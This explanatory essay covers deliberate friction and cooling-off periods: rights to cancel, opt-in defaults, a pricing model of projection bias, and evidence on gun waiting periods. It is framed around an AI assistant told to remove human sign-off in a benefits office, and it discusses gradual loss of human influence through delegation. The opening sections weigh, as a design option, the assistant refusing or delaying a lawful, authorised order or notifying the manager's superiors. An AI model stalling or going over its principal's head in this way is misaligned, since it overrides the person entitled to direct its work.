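# Deliberate friction and cooling-off periods: slowing consequential choices instead of refusing them

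## Why slow a choice instead of blocking it

In design and regulation, friction means a delay, an extra step or a limit that someone deliberately adds to an action that stays permitted. A speed bump is an everyday example. Drivers may still use the road, but crossing the bump fast is uncomfortable and may damage the car, so they slow down. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) cite research from many countries in which speed bumps reduced speeds and pedestrian deaths and injuries.

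Law and software use many kinds of friction, which slows a choice without blocking it. Some laws let a buyer cancel a contract for several days after signing it, and others make people wait before they can collect a gun. Messaging companies cap the number of chats to which a user can forward a message at once. Designers of AI products now add friction to chatbots, which answer questions, and to agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or making payments. A cooling-off period is a kind of friction that gives a person a set time to reconsider a choice, either before or after it takes effect.

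Suppose the manager of a city benefits office uses an AI assistant to run the office's software. Until now, a caseworker has signed off on every claim decision. Facing a backlog, the manager tells the assistant to route all claims to an AI system and remove the human sign-off. The order is lawful, and she has the authority to give it. The assistant can change the settings at once, refuse, or slow the change by complying only after a delay, a review step or a notice to others, such as the caseworkers or her superiors.

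The manager has ordered delegation of control, which means giving an AI system the authority to decide. If she had asked the system to summarise each claim or suggest an answer, the caseworkers would have kept that authority.

### Handovers that add up

One office without a sign-off is a local matter, but the combined effect of many such changes is a larger worry. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known statement of this worry, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably content. Both forms of influence weaken as AI systems take over the work. In the benefits office, a caseworker who thinks a rule is cruel can complain, read it leniently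 or quit, and the office has to take that into account while it needs caseworkers, but has less reason to once it can run without them.

In this account, people as a whole can lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes accumulated delegation as one route to this outcome, in which each transfer of a decision may be reasonable but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so a temporary handover does not qualify. By that definition, the manager's order matters more if the city then dismisses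 its caseworkers, because nobody would be left who could take the work back.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in two gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. The case for gradual disempowerment rests on reasoning about incentives, and a reader may doubt how far those incentives will lead. The underlying risk nonetheless appears on mainstream lists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgments of 272 experts, has a category for loss of human agency that includes people "delegating key decisions to AI systems". One expert in the study held users mainly responsible and looked for remedies in their critical thinking at the point of delegation, which is when friction would act.

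The problem with simply having the assistant refuse is competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach much the same view about national security in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that control slips away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. This pressure could begin before AI systems work alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, so the manager may feel the pressure as soon as the next city's caseworkers clear their claims faster with AI help.

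The same competition constrains the company that supplies the assistant. If the assistant refuses, the manager can switch to a rival product that obeys. The claims then go to an AI system anyway, and the cautious company has lost the customer and any say in how the handover happens. Slowing the order is meant to avoid this. The manager has less reason to leave because she still gets what she asked for, and during the delay she or someone else may reconsider. A later section covers the evidence on leakage, the share of slowed people who get the same thing from a source that does not slow them.

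### The four working parts

Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, define friction as design choices that intentionally slow user interactions. *Are All Design Frictions Equal* (2025) describes friction in smartphone use as extra mandatory interactions that take time and effort and come between people and what they meant to do. Frischmann and Benesch include notices that encourage deliberation and questions that test whether someone understands the consequences of a click. Friction can usefully be divided into four components, which most real designs combine: time, effort, attention and the default.

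Time is the interval between asking for something and getting it. Effort is what the person has to do along the way, such as filling in a form or making a second trip. Either can occur without the other, as with a wait that requires no effort or a form that adds no delay beyond the minutes needed to complete it.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) treats friction as a way to interrupt automatic action and draw people's attention to information they might otherwise miss. In security research that Frischmann and Benesch review, a passive browser warning, such as a change of colour on the screen, could fail to make people safer, while warnings that interrupted the task and required a choice helped.

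The default is what happens if the person does nothing. It matters because change takes time and effort, which many people would rather avoid, as Thaler and Sunstein remark in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021). If the benefits manager forgets about her order during a week's delay, the outcome depends on the default. The sign-off disappears if the order takes effect automatically on the seventh day, but the caseworkers keep their role if the order lapses unless she confirms it.

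The parts of a friction measure can differ in strength. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen studied an app that interrupts users when they try to open another app, typically social media, that they have chosen to restrict. A pop-up combines a message inviting reflection, a short wait and a button for dropping the attempt. Participants closed the target app again on 36% of attempts, and after six weeks the app had cut actual openings by 57%. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested each feature on its own. The button had the strongest effect and the wait also reduced use, but the message did not work. Because these users had installed the app to restrain themselves, the percentages are a poor guide to what happens when somebody else imposes the friction.

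The table sets out the forms of friction that later sections examine.

| Form of friction | Time | Effort | Attention | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to cancel | Days or weeks after the deal | Falls on undoing the deal | A notice of the right | The deal stands |
| Waiting period | A fixed wait before the act | Sometimes a second visit | Little | Depends on the rule: the act goes ahead, or it waits for the person to return |
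| Wait-then-confirm | A fixed wait before the act | A second yes | The question comes up again | The choice lapses |
| Share prompt | Seconds | One tap to dismiss | The main part | Nothing goes out |
| Forwarding limit | A little, through repetition | The main part | Little | The message goes no further |
| Delay or added step in a chatbot | Seconds to minutes | Often a first attempt of one's own | The person's own reasoning | After a delay the answer appears; behind an added step it stays hidden |
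| Approval prompt in an AI agent | As long as the person takes to reply | One click | The main part, until habituation sets in | The agent does not take the action |

Designs that rely on attention alone have an obvious weakness in habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt as people see it repeatedly. Requiring time or effort has a different weakness, because it burdens everyone, including people who have already thought the matter through. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) calls this a central challenge for friction in AI tools, since constraints that make room for independent thought can also add needless delay.

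### Why a wait might change the answer

Because a delay supplies no new facts or arguments, it can change what people choose only if something in the person changes in the meantime. The main theory of what changes comes from the economist George Loewenstein, who in *Out of Control* (1996) groups hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving and strong emotion as visceral factors. These feel good or (usually) bad in themselves, alter how much a person wants particular things, and come and go much faster than tastes do. People handle them sensibly at low intensity. For example, someone slightly sleepy goes home early. At high intensity, they crowd out nearly every other goal, and people act against their own interest, often fully aware that they are doing so.

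Loewenstein writes v(x, a, t) for the value that a person's behaviour places on a good x when the relevant visceral factor is at level a and the good is a time t away. He distinguishes this from the desired value, which is the value the person regards as being in their own interest. Suppose a meal x₁ under mild hunger a₁ and a meal x₂ under strong hunger a₂ have equal desired values. If the meals are available immediately, then v(x₂, a₂, 0) > v(x₁, a₁, 0), meaning that strong hunger makes the person act as if the second meal were worth more than they themselves think it is. If the meals and the hunger both lie in the future, v is about equal for the two meals, so people can plan sensibly for a hunger they do not yet feel.

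A waiting period could therefore work in two ways. The feeling may subside before the person has to act. Even while it lasts, it should have less influence on a choice about next week, because Loewenstein also proposes that a current visceral factor only mildly affects decisions for the future.

He also proposes that people underestimate how strongly such feelings will drive them later and, as time passes, forget how strongly the feelings drove them before. Some people do put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, but on this account many who would benefit from a delay will never arrange one, which gives lawmakers and designers a reason to build it in. High-pressure sellers already act as though the theory were true. They insist that the car will be gone tomorrow and that the offer expires tonight, presumably because they know the customer's excitement will fade.

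One of his examples is a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, in which most of the expectant women surveyed said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth. Most changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain, including women who had given birth before. The reversal fits the theory well, but the earlier, calmer preference was not clearly the right one, since a woman in labour knows something about the pain that she did not feel a month before. A cooling-off period favours the calmer preference. That seems fair for a purchase made under sales pressure, but the theory cannot show that the calmer preference is always the better one.

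A rival explanation is that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein objects that this cannot explain why impulsiveness clusters around food, sex, drugs and anger, or why the smell of baking sells biscuits. He adds that hyperbolic discounting should have led at least some of the women to change their minds before labour started, and none did. The disagreement matters for designs that make people wait and then confirm. If immediacy alone were the problem, the temptation would return at confirmation, when the reward is again within reach. But people will be calmer when they confirm than when they first asked if the problem is a passing feeling.

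Loewenstein called his statements propositions to stress that they were tentative, and his paper assembles findings from many fields without testing any waiting period. It does yield the testable prediction that delay should change choices people make in a passing state but not settled ones. Someone who has wanted the same thing for months should still want it after a week's wait, and will have lost only that week. Rules like this, which help people who would otherwise err and place little burden on everyone else, are called *asymmetric paternalism*, and *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003) argues for them. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) places mandatory waiting periods in the same tradition, as policies that alter the timing of decisions, often with the stated aim of improving them.

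If fewer people go through with a choice after a delay is introduced, that is only weak evidence that the delay helped them cool off, because hassle also makes people give up. A buyer might give up just because the shop is two hours away. The evidence would be stronger if the drop were concentrated among people who were angry, frightened or under pressure when they first asked, and if few of them came back later to make the same choice.

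The benefits manager could be on either side of that line. If she gave the order at the end of a terrible morning, a few days' wait might well change her mind. If she had planned it since the spring and cleared it with the finance department, the theory predicts that she will give the same order after the wait. The handovers that worry Kulveit and colleagues look more like planned or routine decisions. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, say that waiting periods suit decisions made in the heat of the moment, while behaviour on autopilot calls for an interruption that widens what people notice. A delay before a calm and deliberate handover therefore has to help in some other way, by drawing the manager's attention to something she had missed or by giving the caseworkers and her superiors time to object.

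## Rights to cancel after signing

A right to cancel is a cooling-off period that starts when the buyer signs. The contract binds both sides, but for some days the buyer alone can undo it without giving a reason. According to Loewenstein's theory, this should help most when someone agrees to a purchase under sales pressure and feels differently once the salesperson has left.

American lawmakers took the idea of a right to cancel after signing from Britain's Hire Purchase Act 1964 (Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). Hire purchase is a way of paying for goods in instalments. The committee that suggested the British law nonetheless called the notion that adults should not be free to strike a bargain on the spot "novel and not inherently attractive". Michigan passed its own version in 1965, and other states soon followed.

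Most early American cancellation laws targeted doorstep selling. In 1971 a law student told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that a customer can walk out of a shop, but a householder who leaves by the back door still has a salesman in the living room. Some sales talks were also deceptive. Maryland's attorney general gave Congress a camera company's sales script in which the price was $9.97 a year at first and $9.97 a month by the end. The FTC's three-day cancellation rule for doorstep sales took effect in 1974.

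### From signature to refund

In the United States, the current text of *§ 429.1 The Rule* in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations) requires a doorstep seller to give the buyer a dated contract or receipt and two copies of a cancellation form, and to tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel. A buyer who signs on a Monday has until midnight on Thursday, if no public holiday intervenes, to post or deliver a written notice. The seller must refund all payments within 10 business days of receiving it. The buyer must make any delivered goods available for collection at home, and may keep them if the seller doesn't collect them within 20 days. Sellers may not include a waiver of the right in the contract, or transfer the buyer's debt to a finance company before the end of the fifth business day after signing. An FTC leaflet (2019) lists the exceptions, which include sales made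 entirely online, by mail or by telephone.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) covers distance and doorstep sales and gives buyers 14 days to cancel. For services, the period starts when the parties make the contract. For goods, it starts on delivery, so someone whose shoes arrive on 8 March has until 22 March. The buyer cancels by sending a standard form or any other clear statement before the deadline, even if it arrives later. The seller then has 14 days to refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but may hold the money until the goods come back or the buyer proves they have been sent. Buyers usually pay the return postage, and they pay for any loss of value if they handled the goods more than an inspection required.

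If the seller never mentions the right, the period lasts another 12 months. The right does not cover some purchases, including made-to-measure goods, food that spoils quickly and downloads that began with the buyer's express consent. Member states may extend the period to 30 days for sales that follow an uninvited visit to the buyer's home.

The latest European change makes cancelling easier. De Smedt explains in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* that since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function. Under the wording in Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023), the function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available for the whole withdrawal period. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection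 law update*, Germany proposed the function after trying something similar at home, and the aim is to make withdrawing from an online contract as easy as entering it.

Britain plans to extend the right for subscriptions, where doing nothing can cost a customer money every month. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, everyone who takes out a subscription will have 14 days to cancel, however they signed up. PPC Land's *UK subscription refund rules finalised and streaming firms won't like it* explains that they will get another 14 days each time a trial, or a contract of a year or more, renews automatically. Customers can waive the initial right for digital content but not the renewal right, according to Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay*, and those who cancel after a renewal will receive a proportionate refund. Businesses had warned that people would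 binge on content and then cancel, but the government prioritised consumer protection. Subscription Insider's *UK Accelerates Subscription Rules to January 2027, Shortening Compliance Runway* (2026) notes that the provisions were not yet in force on 10 August 2026. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* reports that the Prime Minister that day moved the start date from spring 2027 to January 2027.

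### How often buyers cancel

Few American buyers seem to use their right to cancel. In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer this right. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers a written notice. Of those 155 businesses, 35% said that buyers never cancelled within three days, another 29% said that fewer than 1% did, and only 3% said that at least 10% did.

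Telling buyers aloud about their right to cancel appeared to make cancellation more likely. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers aloud. Sovern suggests that many people do not read the form, and that hearing the seller mention cancellation makes it feel acceptable. One seller avoided mentioning it for that reason, explaining that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

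The gap is statistically significant, but the sellers chose whether to go through the contract aloud, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as size. A contractor who has signed twenty customers is more likely than one who has signed two thousand to be able to report that nobody ever cancelled. If smaller firms are also less likely to go through the contract aloud, part of the gap would appear even if doing so had no effect.

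The sample has other weaknesses, most of which Sovern acknowledges. It consisted of 175 home-improvement contractors and 25 gyms, because businesses that sold only door to door had become rare. Sellers who use heavy pressure may have been the least willing to talk to a researcher, and those who did talk may have misremembered or slanted their answers.

Older studies had similar results, however. In 1981 the FTC sponsored a survey of more than 1,400 consumers, and not one reported using the doorstep rule to cancel. Few had much reason to, since only 28 said they were less than very satisfied with a purchase. Timing may also have mattered, because about 82% of buyers received their goods only after the three-day cancellation period had ended and so had little basis for judging them before then. In a companion survey, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled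 0.3% of contracts within three days, though many executives did not know their own companies' figures.

The right also costs sellers little. When Sovern's assistants asked businesses what it had cost them, 65% of those who answered said it had cost nothing and another 18% said very little. The industry had feared far worse in the 1960s, when a lawyer for the direct-selling company Amway told senators to expect "a total destruction of our industry". When the FTC asked for comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant to object was a fresh fish seller who worried that customers who cancelled would get to keep the fish for free.

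### Why people keep what they regret

A buyer who has cooled off may still not cancel, because cancelling takes another decision and some work, and by then several habits of mind make the buyer more likely to keep the deal.

One reason buyers may not use a right to cancel is the endowment effect, the tendency of people to value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had. Buyers still waiting for delivery may feel some of this too, since another study found that holding a restaurant coupon made people like that restaurant more. People also tend to discard evidence that a past decision was a mistake. And when they buy thinking they can always back out, they overestimate how likely they are to do so.

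Salespeople can strengthen these tendencies. In *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, Hoeppner (2012) argues that a right to cancel gives sellers a reason to seek a commitment that will last beyond the cooling-off period. One technique relies on reciprocity, the urge to return a favour. The salesperson proposes a large order, then offers a smaller one when the customer hesitates, which looks like a concession that the customer should match. Another relies on consistency, the wish to act in line with what one has already said and done. Hoeppner cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that sales organisations had responded to cooling-off laws by getting customers to fill in the sales agreement themselves.

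Hoeppner predicts that these pressures and the trouble of cancelling will reinforce each other, so that too many people sign and too few withdraw. The prediction is theoretical, but the low cancellation rates in Sovern's survey are consistent with it.

The right to cancel can also help close a sale. A salesperson can truthfully tell a hesitant customer that signing commits them to nothing for three days. The economist Richard Thaler, whom Sovern quotes, described two stages of a money-back trial. At first the customer weighs only the trouble of taking the product home and returning it, which seems small. Two weeks later they are used to owning it, and giving it up feels like a loss. Suppose 100 people would sign without a right to cancel, the right persuades five more to sign, and one of the 105 cancels. The rule has then produced four extra contracts, some of them with the hesitant customers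 it was supposed to protect.

Nobody has measured how often this happens. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the sellers who answered thought the right to cancel made buyers more willing to buy, while 58% did not. At least one business has also cited the right in its own defense. During litigation over a loan, the lender First Alliance pointed out in the media that the borrower had had two chances to cancel.

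### Opting out and opting in

If inertia is the main obstacle, the law could let the deal lapse unless the buyer confirms it. This is wait-then-confirm, which consumer lawyers usually call opting in. Hoeppner favours it and compares it with German law on minors, under which a contract generally depends on the consent of the child's legal representative. In a doorstep sale, the buyer's future self would act as the representative. In the United States, the National Consumer Law Center proposed the same idea much earlier, in a 1970 model law under which people who bought away from the seller's premises would owe nothing until they affirmed the purchase in writing.

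Paul Harrison and Josh Newton of Deakin University compared the two defaults. Australian law at the time gave buyers 10 days to cancel an unsolicited purchase, typically one from a door-to-door or telephone seller. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an online survey of 759 people, who made an initial choice and then faced one of three arrangements. The first group could change their minds by contacting the seller. The second group had to contact the seller to confirm their choice. The seller contacted the third group and asked whether they wanted to opt in.

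Nobody in the first group changed their mind, and nobody in the second took the step open to them. In the third group, 70% kept their first choice and 30% switched to the alternative. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016) attributes these results to inertia and concludes that opting in may protect people far better. The centre is an advocacy group and commissioned the research.

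The results suggest that silence is poor evidence of satisfaction. If the groups were alike, about 30% of the first group would also have preferred the alternative, yet none of them acted. The case for opting in is weaker than the centre suggests, because the people who switched had a reminder as well as a different default. Adding a fourth group, whom the seller asked whether they wanted to cancel, would have shown whether the reminder or the default made the difference. The setting was also an online survey with no salesperson, which may explain why two groups did nothing.

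Under Harrison's own proposal, the contract would lapse unless the buyer contacted the company between 24 and 48 hours after signing, and the company could not contact the buyer in the meantime. He expects people who really want the product to confirm. But the second group faced a similar arrangement, and on the centre's reading, people in it failed to confirm even choices they were happy with. Harrison's rule would therefore stop a great many good sales as well as bad ones.

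The default, meaning what happens if the buyer does nothing, probably matters more than the length of the period. American lawmakers chose three days largely by intuition, and the advocates who wanted five or seven had no evidence that more time would change the outcome. Extra days help a buyer who is about to cancel, but they do little for one who keeps putting it off and nothing for one who never learned of the right. Changing the default alters the result for every buyer who does nothing, and in these studies nearly all buyers did nothing.

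When the cancellation period starts also matters. A 14-day period that starts on delivery gives the buyer time to examine the product, whereas a three-day period that starts at signing may end before the product arrives.

In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make certain lenders disclose their terms at least three days before taking a security interest in someone's home. House and Senate negotiators replaced this with a right to cancel within three days afterwards, and did not explain the change in their report. The change meant that a borrower who did nothing would be committed, which would not have been the case under the House version.

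### Whether an unused right still deters

Defenders of the right can reply that low cancellation rates are a sign of success. If sellers know that bullied customers can cancel, they may stop bullying them, and few customers will then need to cancel. Several state officials told the FTC in the early 1970s that complaints had dropped sharply after their states passed cooling-off laws. The president of a Maryland consumer association said that his group had not received a single complaint about home sales since the state's law took effect.

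Other testimony from the same hearings is harder to reconcile with this. Michigan already had a cooling-off law, and its consumer council had received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year, but only seven of those customers had tried to cancel within three business days. Many sellers had also offered refunds before the law required it. In the 1981 survey, 81% of the 53 executives who reported knowing their company's practice before 1974 said it had already let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days.

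To deter high-pressure selling, a right to cancel must also be costly to sellers. Tactics that win ten extra contracts in every hundred are still profitable if one customer cancels, and most of the sellers in Sovern's survey said the right had cost them almost nothing. Sovern concludes that such rare cancellations are unlikely to deter an unscrupulous merchant. This does not fully settle whether the right deters hard selling, because sellers who would have faced many cancellations may have left the trade or changed their methods before the survey.

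A comparison between places with and without the law would be more informative. The 1981 consumer survey included one for telephone sales, which only some states' cooling-off laws covered. In those states, 76.6% of buyers were very satisfied with their purchases, compared with 69.6% elsewhere. The difference is consistent with deterrence, but the researchers warned that the samples were small. People in the states without a law were also slightly more likely to believe that they had a right to cancel, so it is hard to credit the law for the difference. Deterrence remains possible, but there is little evidence for it.

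### Goods that arrive in a box

People return ordinary purchases much more readily. American retailers took back goods worth 8.77% of their sales in 2012, and a 2008 industry report put the rate for online shops at around 7%. Sovern, who cites both figures, warns against comparing them directly with his own because shop returns include unwanted gifts and some fraud. Still, the figures show that inertia does not stop everyone from returning a purchase.

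The European right to withdraw serves different purposes for online and doorstep sales. For online goods, it mostly lets people inspect what they could not see before buying, and the new withdrawal function should help with that. Someone who orders a coat online may find that it is too small when it arrives, and can easily act on that new information because they have no salesperson to disappoint and have made no promise in person. For doorstep contracts, the right relies on reflection alone, and its record is poor. A homeowner who signs for a new roof at the kitchen table has nothing to inspect for weeks, and the reasons for doubt are the same as when they signed.

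### When the seller changes the price

Sellers may also respond to a cancellation rule by changing what they charge. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, show that this can make such a rule help buyers or leave them worse off. Their model has a single seller and buyers whose enthusiasm comes and goes. The buyers suffer from projection bias, which Loewenstein and two colleagues defined formally in 2003 as the habit of expecting one's future tastes to resemble one's present ones. A person now in state s′ predicts that a product will be worth

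ũ(s | s′) = α·u(s′) + (1 − α)·u(s)

in state s, where u is the product's true worth in each state. The number α measures the bias. At 0 people predict correctly, and at 1 they expect to feel for ever as they do now.

Suppose an exercise bike is worth €100 to an owner who feels motivated and €40 to one who does not. Each of 100 potential buyers has an even chance of being motivated on any occasion, so the bike is worth €70 on average. If α is one half, buyers predict that the bike's value in the other mood will be halfway between its true value in that mood and its value to them now. A motivated buyer therefore thinks the bike would be worth €70 in an unmotivated spell, and expects an average value of €85. An unmotivated buyer thinks it would be worth only €70 in a motivated spell, and expects an average value of €55.

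Suppose each bike costs the seller €44. At €55, all 100 buyers buy one and the seller makes a profit of €1,100. At €85, only the 50 who are motivated that day buy, but the profit is €2,050, so the seller chooses the higher price. Those 50 people each pay €85 for a bike worth €70 on average, so together they lose €750.

Under wait-then-confirm, which Michel and Stenzel call a mandatory cooling-off period, buyers must accept the offer twice. At €85, only the 25 people who are motivated on both occasions confirm, and the seller's profit falls to €1,025. A price of €55 still earns €1,100, because even unmotivated buyers accept it both times. The seller therefore lowers the price to €55, and the 100 buyers gain €1,500 in total.

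With a right to cancel, which the paper calls a return policy, buyers decide with the bike in front of them and keep it only if it is worth the price to them at that moment. The seller now does best by charging €100 and selling to the 25 who are motivated both times, and nobody loses money or gains anything.

The table repeats the sums for a cheaper and a dearer bike. It leaves out the cost of waiting and of sending bikes back.

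| Cost of each bike | No rule | Right to cancel | Wait-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | Price €55, buyers gain €1,500 | Price €70, buyers gain €1,500 | Price €55, buyers gain €1,500 |
| €44 | Price €85, buyers lose €750 | Price €100, buyers break even | Price €55, buyers gain €1,500 |
| €60 | Price €85, buyers lose €750 | Price €100, buyers break even | Price €85, buyers lose €375 |

For the cheap bike, neither rule is better than having no rule, so any return postage or impatience leaves buyers worse off. For the most expensive bike, making buyers wait and then confirm only halves the loss, and a right to cancel reduces it further. A regulator would need to know something about costs and buyers before choosing between the rules.

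Michel and Stenzel also assume that people always cancel when they should and confirm when they want to, which the surveys and the Deakin experiment call into question. Suppose instead that buyers of the €44 bike sign expecting to send it back if their enthusiasm fades, and then never do. The seller still charges €100, all 50 motivated buyers keep a bike worth €70 on average, and together they lose €1,500, twice as much as with no rule. Inertia would also be a problem for wait-then-confirm. If nobody remembered to confirm, the seller would sell nothing and the buyers would miss the whole €1,500 gain. Any AI system that lets an unconfirmed order lapse carries the same risk.

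## Waiting periods before a purchase or procedure

A buyer who does nothing after signing a contract usually stays bound by it, even where the law allows cancellation. With a waiting period, inertia favors not going ahead, because the purchase or procedure cannot be completed until the time has passed. Some American states make people wait several days between buying a gun and receiving it. Officials record every death, so researchers can compare gun deaths before and after a state changed its rule, which is more reliable evidence than a seller's memory of how many customers cancelled.

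### How a wait could prevent a death

Under a waiting-period law for guns, a customer starts the purchase at a dealer, who keeps the gun until the wait is over, typically two to seven days later. The customer then comes back to collect it. Everyone who could lawfully own a gun before the law still can.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, describe three ways a waiting period could save lives. Suppose a man loses a fight in a bar and drives to a gun shop. He may calm down before he can collect the gun. He may still be angry when he collects it, but the other man has left town. Or he may hear about the wait at the counter and go home without buying anything. Each outcome prevents a shooting, but the wait changes his mind about the shooting only if he calms down.

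The idea that the feeling passes draws on Loewenstein's work on visceral states. Luca and colleagues add the example that domestic violence rose by 10% after the local American football team lost a game it had been expected to win. Fans' anger after such a loss subsides within a week.

A short wait has no effect on a gun that is already in the house, and the danger that comes with a new gun lasts much longer than any waiting period. Cummings and Koepsell, in *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, compared each of 353 suicide victims and 117 homicide victims with five similar people. Buying a handgun from a licensed dealer was associated with roughly twice the risk of either kind of death, and the risk was still raised more than five years after the purchase. A wait of a few days can affect only the beginning of that period, so a very large effect on total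 deaths would be surprising.

### Comparing states that changed their laws

Luca and colleagues collected every change to state handgun waiting periods between 1970 and 2014 and compared them with annual counts of gun deaths. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia as a state, had a waiting period at some point in those years. The researchers also counted states whose permit systems delay every handgun sale.

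Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that did not. Suppose gun homicides fall from 6.0 to 4.7 per 100,000 people in the adopting states, and from 5.0 to 4.8 elsewhere. The rate fell by 1.3 in the adopting states and 0.2 in the others, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 1.1 per 100,000. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a recession, and of anything permanent about a state, such as a tradition of hunting, but not of other changes in the adopting states at about the same time, such as a new style of policing.

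In the researchers' version, the natural logarithm of the death rate in state s and year t is

r = α(s) + λ(t) + β·W + γ·B + other factors,

where α is the state's usual level and λ is the national level in that year. W is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if it does not, and B does the same for background checks. The other factors include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. For gun homicides β came out at −0.186. Because r is a logarithm, this means a waiting period multiplies the death rate by e^(−0.186), or about 0.83, which is a fall of about 17%.

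That would be roughly 36 fewer gun homicides a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so people who could not get a gun quickly do not seem to have killed by other means.

A state might introduce a waiting period because its violence is already changing, so Luca and colleagues ran a second test on waiting periods that Congress imposed. The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, which took effect in February 1994, required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers and a five-day wait to give local police time to run them. The wait ended in November 1998, when a national instant check replaced it. Only 19 states gained a new waiting period from the Act, because the rest already had one or could check buyers instantly. Some of the states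 with instant checks gained the background check without the wait, which helps separate the effects of the two.

In these years, too, the researchers estimated that a wait reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by about 6%. Ludwig and Cook's earlier study, *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, had found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues argue that it misclassified many states. Alabama and Pennsylvania, for example, already had two-day waits before the Act, so the Act did not introduce them. In all, Luca and colleagues recoded 16 states.

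The homicide result does not depend on any single state, and most of the fall appears after the law. But the result is less solid than the two matching figures of 17% suggest. The simplest version of the Brady analysis, which leaves out background checks and the other factors, gives a fall of about 10% that could easily be due to chance. The effect is also smaller when states are weighted equally rather than by population, so large states account for much of it.

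The suicide result is weaker. Difference-in-differences would overstate the law's effect if gun suicides were already falling faster in the adopting states for some unrelated reason. To guard against this, Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own straight-line trend. With the full set of other factors included, the fall in gun homicides shrank from about 17% to about 12% and stayed statistically significant. The fall in gun suicides shrank from 7% to about 1%, and suicides by other methods rose by about 5%. This does not show that the wait failed to prevent suicides, because a straight-line trend can also absorb part of a real effect that builds up slowly. But the estimate depends on whether state trends are included, and statisticians reasonably disagree about that.

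### A second team reaches a different answer

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) studied nearly the same question in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* and found almost the opposite. They also compared changes within states and included licensing rules that delay a purchase. They found that a delay reduced firearm suicides by between 2% and 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides. Data from 1990 to 2013 gave no consistent evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides, according to a release from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where some of the team worked.

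Luca and colleagues found that waiting periods had a large effect on homicide and a fragile one on suicide, while Edwards and colleagues found a modest effect on suicide and none on homicide. The studies cover different years and classify some laws differently. Reclassifying 16 states was enough to change the conclusion about the Brady Act, so such choices could plausibly explain the gap, and the 17% figure should not be treated as settled.

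There is good reason to expect waiting periods to reduce suicides, even if only slightly. Joshua Robinson, a member of Edwards's team, points out that many suicides are impulsive, that guns are by far the deadliest method, and that only about 10% of people who survive an attempt later die by suicide. A waiting period could therefore save even someone who does not reconsider and attempts suicide that week, because they are much more likely to survive without a gun.

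### The largest estimate for suicide

A newer study, *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), used longer records and found a larger effect. It compared 10 states that adopted a waiting period with 13 that never had one, using county death records from 1959 to 2019.

They estimated what each county's suicide rate would have been without the law. They first calculated each county's usual rate and the national year-to-year changes, using only the years and counties with no waiting period. They added the two to predict the rate in counties that had a waiting period, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rate to get the effect. On average, waiting periods reduced firearm suicides by 0.92 per 100,000 people, or 12%. A 2025 draft by Compta and Hadah had estimated a reduction of 0.5 per 100,000, which was not statistically significant.

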